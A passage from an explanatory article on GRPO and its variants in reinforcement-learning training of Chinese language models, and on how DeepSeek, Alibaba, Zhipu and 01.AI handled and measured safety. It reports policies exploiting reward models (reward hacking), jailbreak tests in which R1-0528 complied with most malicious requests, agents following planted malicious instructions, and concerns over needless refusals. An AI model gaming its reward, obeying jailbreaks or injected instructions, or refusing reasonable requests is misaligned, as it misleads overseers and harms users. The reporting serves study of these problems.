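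The long version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published later, compares GRPO with PPO by training a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each method. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called $\lambda$ had its usual value of 0.95, but came close when $\lambda$ was 1.0.

This setting controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions about later tokens instead of the final reward. At 0.95, the direct influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token of distance, so about 0.6% remains 100 tokens earlier. At 1.0, it doesn't shrink. PPO therefore caught up when it relied less on the value model, which fits DeepSeek's argument that such predictions are hard to learn. They are especially hard to learn for long reasoning, where the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

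The comparison supports GRPO mainly as the method that is easier to use and needs fewer resources. A well-tuned PPO performed nearly as well, but it required more tuning and an extra model.

### DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5

DeepSeek used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and again for DeepSeek-V3 in December, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, writing, role-play and question answering, so a single kind of reward was no longer enough.

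DeepSeek used rule-based rewards wherever it could. For certain mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For programming problems, test cases supplied the feedback. DeepSeek considers such rewards more reliable because they are hard to manipulate.

A reward model judged responses to the remaining questions. If a question had a known answer that could take many forms, the model judged whether the response matched it. For tasks such as creative writing, it judged the response without a reference answer. DeepSeek trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgment, to make it harder for the policy to exploit. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments as feedback.

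GRPO's normalization suits such a mixture because the advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Rule-based rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as reward-model scores of 7, 5, 5 and 5. The drawback is that scores of 5.01, 5, 5 and 5 also give the same advantages, though a difference that small may be noise.

It is hard to tell how much GRPO contributed to DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek also changed the SFT data. An internal DeepSeek-R1 model produced reasoning data that was accurate but too long and poorly formatted. To get the accuracy without the length, DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain, such as code or mathematics, with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Each problem appeared in the experts' SFT data twice, once with its original answer and once with an R1 answer and a system prompt that asked for reflection and verification. After hundreds of reinforcement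 learning steps, the expert models combined the two styles even without that prompt. DeepSeek then selected their best answers as SFT data for the final model.

In a test on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, such data raised the score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, from 74.6% to 83.2%, while the average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. On a set of programming problems, the score rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with only slightly longer answers. DeepSeek reports no similar before-and-after test for GRPO in DeepSeek-V3 and says only that reinforcement learning improved benchmark scores, especially where SFT data was scarce.

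Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report describes an offline stage with DPO followed by an online stage with GRPO. GRPO learns from the whole group of answers, while Qwen2's online DPO used only the best and worst.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to rules

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, both built on DeepSeek-V3's pre-trained model. It trained R1-Zero without SFT, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learned to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

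The settings had also changed since DeepSeekMath. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question instead of 64, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, later raised to 65,536. It lowered the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. These changes let the policy move much further from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added SFT before each of two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

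### Long wrong answers

GRPO's popularity after R1 drew attention to the two divisions in its formulas. The first divides by answer length, $1/|y_i|$. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages the policy to make its wrong answers longer and its correct answers shorter. If so, longer answers during training are not always a sign of better reasoning.

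"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the paper's experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy.

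Liu and colleagues found the same fault in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include the division. DeepSeek's formulas for V3 and R1 don't include it either, but they are written for whole answers instead of tokens, so they don't show whether the training code included it.

The size of the effect varies. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 GSM8K questions had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct answers stayed at 212. The change is small, but it was measured early in training and on easy questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that training with the length division was unstable on a pre-trained Qwen3 model, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but stable on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers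 and whose own answers varied less in length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones and reached the same conclusion with and without the length bias.

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University instead averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that each token counts equally whether its answer is long or short. Together with several other changes, this raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's AIME score to 50%, from 30% with plain GRPO. DeepSeek's own training of the same model had reached 47%.

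The token-level average added only 1 of the 20 points, though the researchers found that it made training more stable. The largest gain from a single change, 8 points, came from replacing groups in which all the answers were correct or all were wrong. Two changes to the handling of answers that approached or exceeded the length limit added 9 points together, and a higher upper limit for clipping added 2. The researchers added the changes one after another, so each figure depends on the order.

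The change to clipping was meant to keep the answers varied. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raised the upper $\epsilon$ to 0.28, and DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a much wider clipping range often sped up training without making it unstable.

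### Which questions count most

The second disputed division is by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is

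$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to $s$. Without the division it is proportional to $s^2$. With eight answers, $s$ is 0.5 if four are correct and about 0.33 if one is. Other things being equal, the harder question therefore has 66% of the influence of the evenly split one under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. An evenly split question still counts most under both methods, and the division only narrows the gap.

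Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. For large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every question. GRPO gives that gain more than twice as much weight on a question with a 5% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of questions reached a 99% success rate with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. The simulation used a separate adjustable number for each question instead of a language model, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

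Under either method, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 216,000 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards, and 17% of groups of 64. DAPO discards these groups and samples new questions until the batch is full.

| Method | Divides an answer's token terms by | Divides by standard deviation | Groups with equal rewards |
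|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's length | Yes | Kept, without effect |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | No | Kept, without effect |
| DAPO | All tokens in the group | Yes | Replaced |

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that replacing groups requires extra sampling. But according to the DAPO researchers, the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes, and their model reached the same score sooner with replacement. DAPO's result also shows that a model can do well without removing the division by the standard deviation.

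### Groups of two and the RLHF objective

Dividing by the standard deviation also reduces the smallest possible group, two answers, to a simple comparison. Each reward is half the difference between the two rewards away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half that difference. The better answer therefore always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO then uses only which answer is better, as methods based on pairwise preferences do. It still differs from offline DPO in its loss and in its use of newly generated answers.

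With larger groups, the size of the differences matters again, but only relative to the group's spread. GRPO therefore doesn't maximize the same quantity as standard RLHF, which uses the raw reward. Its KL penalty also differs from the standard one. The formula for $D$ gives the right average value for answers from the current policy, but Vojnovic and Yun show that it affects training like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. In effect, the penalty averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, so it mainly discourages the policy from abandoning answers the reference model would give.

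GRPO's best policy therefore differs from the one Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Both policies raise the probability of better answers, but in GRPO the amount depends on how each answer compares with the rest of its group. Removing the division by the standard deviation and using the ordinary KL penalty would restore the RLHF objective.

The swapped penalty matters less when $\beta$ is small. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that even at 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, the reward may largely determine the result. R1 used 0.001, and DAPO dropped the penalty because a reasoning model has to diverge far from its initial model.

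## How the reports handled safety

All four developers describe safety work, but they did it at different stages. Some filtered data before pre-training, some included safety in the SFT examples, and some included it in the judgments used to guide DPO, PPO or GRPO. Only Zhipu and Alibaba published safety scores for their 2024 chat models, and their tests measure different things.

### Filtered text and corrected answers

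01.AI first cleaned the web pages for Yi's pre-training with rules and word lists. These filters missed much of the harmful material in Chinese pages, which had an unusually high share of pornography and gambling. *Yi* reports that 01.AI therefore added trained classifiers, including one that removed pages containing violence, pornography or political propaganda.

Filtering limits what a model learns, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond to dangerous requests. To teach this, 01.AI listed risks including self-harm, hate speech, superstition and cybersecurity threats, and mixed examples of each into the SFT dialogues. It also included prompts that simulated attacks, which it says made the model more resistant to malicious use, but it gives neither a score nor the number of safety examples.

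01.AI also built its own test of helpfulness and harmlessness, but withheld the results because the test's criteria and prompts might have been unfair to other companies' models. It published only outside ratings such as Chatbot Arena's, where a model can rank well without being safe.

Zhipu also started with keywords and a list of banned websites. For GLM-4's post-training, it checked every training sample and removed any that seemed risky. A red team, a group that tries to provoke unsafe answers, then questioned the model continually. Annotators improved the harmful answers it found, and Zhipu trained the model further on the improved versions. As in online training, the examples came from the model's own mistakes. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers the red team found or whether they became less common.

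By the end of 2024, 01.AI had extended its safety work beyond training. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes rewards that favor safe answers, a filter on users' prompts and another on the model's answers. 01.AI offers Yi-Lightning through its own platform, where it can apply the filters to every conversation. People who download the older Yi models and run them themselves get only the protection that came from training. 01.AI published no safety score for Yi-Lightning.

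### Safety as a preference

ChatGLM's annotators made one overall choice that covered both helpfulness and safety. They counted an answer as unsafe if it was harmful or toxic, or might provoke controversy. Hou and colleagues trained the reward model only on these choices.

A single choice is simple to collect but doesn't record the annotator's reason. Suppose one answer gives detailed but risky medical advice and the other recommends seeing a doctor. If the annotator picks the second, the label doesn't show whether the first lost because it was dangerous or because it was inaccurate. The reward model has to learn the difference from many other comparisons, and it may instead learn to score cautious answers higher in general.

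Neither AlignBench nor Zhipu's human evaluation had a safety category, so the gains from DPO and PPO on those tests are not evidence that ChatGLM became safer.

For R1, DeepSeek later trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each general prompt belonged to either the safety or the helpfulness dataset, and only the corresponding model scored its answers. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

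GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares safety scores with helpfulness scores. The drawback is that a needlessly cautious answer to a safety prompt loses no helpfulness reward. Whether it loses any reward at all depends on DeepSeek's labeling guidelines, which are not included in the paper's description of the reward model.

### Written principles as feedback

Alibaba and DeepSeek both drew on constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes principles, and a language model uses them to produce or judge training data. This reduces the need for people to label harmful material.

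For Qwen2, Alibaba compiled a set of principles to follow and things to avoid, then had language models write some answers that complied with the principles and others that broke them. For example, if a principle protects private addresses and a prompt asks where a named person lives, a refusal can serve as an SFT example. It can also be the preferred answer in a DPO pair where the rejected answer reveals the address.

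The instructions determine which answer in each pair is better, so nobody has to judge the pair afterwards. But a model told to break a rule may do so blatantly, and a model trained on such pairs learns little about borderline cases. Yang and colleagues don't publish the principles, the number of pairs or a comparison with a model trained without them.

DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 vote several times on answers to open-ended questions and used the votes as training feedback. It could steer the training towards written principles by adding them to the judging model's input. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits this method with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but does not list the principles or say how many concerned safety. The same method could be used to promote other qualities, such as a clear writing style.

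### What GLM-4's score measured

Zhipu tested GLM-4 on the Chinese part of SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories. The May 2024 version of GLM-4 had an unweighted average of 87.2 across the categories, close to Claude 3 Opus at 87.5 and behind GPT-4 (0613) at 89.7.

A model can score well on these multiple-choice questions and still write a harmful answer when asked for one. For example, a question might describe a gas leak in a kitchen and ask which action is safest. Picking "open a window" takes some knowledge of gas, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who wanted to cause a leak.

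Zeng and colleagues attribute GLM-4's lag behind GPT-4 partly to a lack of knowledge, particularly in physical health, which they say requires common sense about the physical world. GLM-4 scored 92.3 in that category, below GPT-4 (0613) at 96.7 but slightly above both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Its largest gap was in unfairness and bias, where it scored 66.0 and the three GPT-4 models scored between 73.3 and 75.0.

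This illustrates a broader objection to safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and compared it with their results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could improve them by pre-training a better model, without doing any safety work. The objection applies only to particular benchmarks, because the correlation was weak or negative for some other tests.

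### What Qwen2's scores measured

Alibaba collected prompts in several languages that were likely to get round a model's safety training, and counted its model's harmful responses. This test is closer to the risk that matters to users. Alibaba's Qwen team gave averages over nine languages in the model's June 2024 launch post, but Yang and colleagues published different figures in the technical report a month later.

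| Harmful responses | GPT-4, June | Qwen2-72B, June | GPT-4, July | Qwen2-72B, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fraud | 3% | 2% | 3.40% | 2.41% |
| Pornography | 27% | 31% | 23.63% | 22.91% |
| Privacy | 3% | 2% | 3.37% | 2.47% |

In the June launch post, Qwen2 did worse than GPT-4 on pornography, and the team called the two models comparable after a significance test. In the July technical report, Qwen2 came out slightly ahead, and Yang and colleagues wrote that it performed better than GPT-4. They don't explain the change. According to a note on the launch post, the technical report takes precedence where the two give different results for the chat models.

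The earlier conclusion is better supported. Alibaba did not publish the number of prompts, but the English and Chinese percentages in the launch post are all consistent with 30 prompts per category in each language. Nine languages would make about 270 prompts per category. If the July test was of similar size, Qwen2's lead on pornography amounts to about two answers. Its lead over Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, is much more convincing. Mixtral gave harmful responses to 15.03% of the privacy prompts and 33.82% of the pornography prompts.

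The results also differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In the June results, Qwen2 gave harmful responses to 63% of the English prompts about pornography and 53% of the Chinese ones, but only 7% of the French ones. GPT-4's rates were 37%, 43% and 3%.

The Qwen2 report's safety test counted a refusal as a success and included no harmless prompts. A model that refused every request would have got the best possible score, 0% harmful responses, so the results don't show how often Qwen2 refused reasonable questions.

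### A good judge of safety

DeepSeek's only safety figure for V3 comes from RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 on the safety questions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 88.1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6 in its June version and 91.1 in its October version.

The score matters because DeepSeek used the model as a judge in training, but it doesn't measure how safe the model's own answers are. The report's chat evaluations cover knowledge, code, mathematics and open-ended conversation, but none of them tests for harmful answers.

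Taking the majority of six votes raised the safety score only modestly, to 89.5. If the votes were independent and each was right 87% of the time, a majority vote of just three would be right about 95% of the time. The votes must therefore share many of their mistakes, and adding more votes can't remove those.

DeepSeek-R1 reasoned better than DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower as a judge of safety. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) lists R1 at 95.6 on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 73.3 on safety, compared with 84.3 and 87.0 for V3. The two evaluations may have used different prompts, but the gap on safety is large. A 671-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging scored 88.3 on safety.

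### What Chinese rules required

Companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China must also comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government agencies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The measures don't apply to organizations that develop models without offering them to the public there.

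The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content such as incitement to subvert state power. Providers must also act against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the problem, for example through further training, and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

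In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that set numerical thresholds for these duties. It lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights.

| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Unusable if over 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| General test questions | At least 2,000 in the bank, and at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
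| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the bank, and at least 95% of a sample refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the bank, and at most 5% of a sample refused |

A model that refuses everything would fail the last threshold, which addresses the weakness in Alibaba's test. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't comply by blocking those subjects. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025.

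TC260-003 requires developers to treat output safety as one of the main criteria in training, but it does not require them to use SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Zhipu's practice of correcting harmful answers would fit the duty to fix problems through further training, but red teams are also common in countries without such a rule. The labs' reports don't include results for the required question banks, so it is unclear from them whether a company met the thresholds or which training method helped. The first Yi chat models and the January version of GLM-4 also came out before the final document.

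Political content is central to the Chinese rules but almost absent from the published tests. Zhipu removed highly sensitive questions from SafetyBench because companies' filters might block them and distort the comparison. Alibaba tested four categories, none of them political.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Qwen2 refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and other taboo subjects. Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, described a weekend of tests by the developer Leonard Lin, in which the model seemed very sensitive to differences in the prompt. A refusal rate from a single wording could therefore be misleading. A refusal that counts as safe under Chinese rules may also look like censorship to a user elsewhere.

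### Later tests of Chinese models

ChineseSafe, a benchmark released in October 2024, covers some of what the labs' own tests left out. Its 205,034 examples include politically sensitive material, pornography, and words altered to get past filters. The model has to classify each text as safe or unsafe. The researchers found that many models were weak on particular kinds of content. But like SafetyBench, ChineseSafe tests whether a model recognizes a problem, not what it writes in response to a request.

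DeepSeek published a much broader safety evaluation with the long version of the R1 paper. The evaluation used six public benchmarks and DeepSeek's own test sets, and it covered several languages and jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate and comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It warned that a successful jailbreak could be more serious with R1, because better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable.

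R1's safety rating rose to "superior" with DeepSeek's external risk-control system, in which a language model reviews answers against written standards, including compliance with local laws. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system, but could test other companies' models only with whatever filters those companies use. The comparison without risk control may therefore understate R1's relative safety. That comparison is still more relevant to people who download R1, because they don't get DeepSeek's filters. They can also fine-tune the model, which DeepSeek acknowledges could weaken its protections.

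The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was more critical in September 2025, after testing R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and DeepSeek-V3.1 against American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

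The two evaluations contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different models for comparison. DeepSeek used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the American center included models from 2025, such as GPT-5. The center did not test the original DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, and V3.1 had gone through further training, so the center's figures can't supply what is missing from the V3 report.
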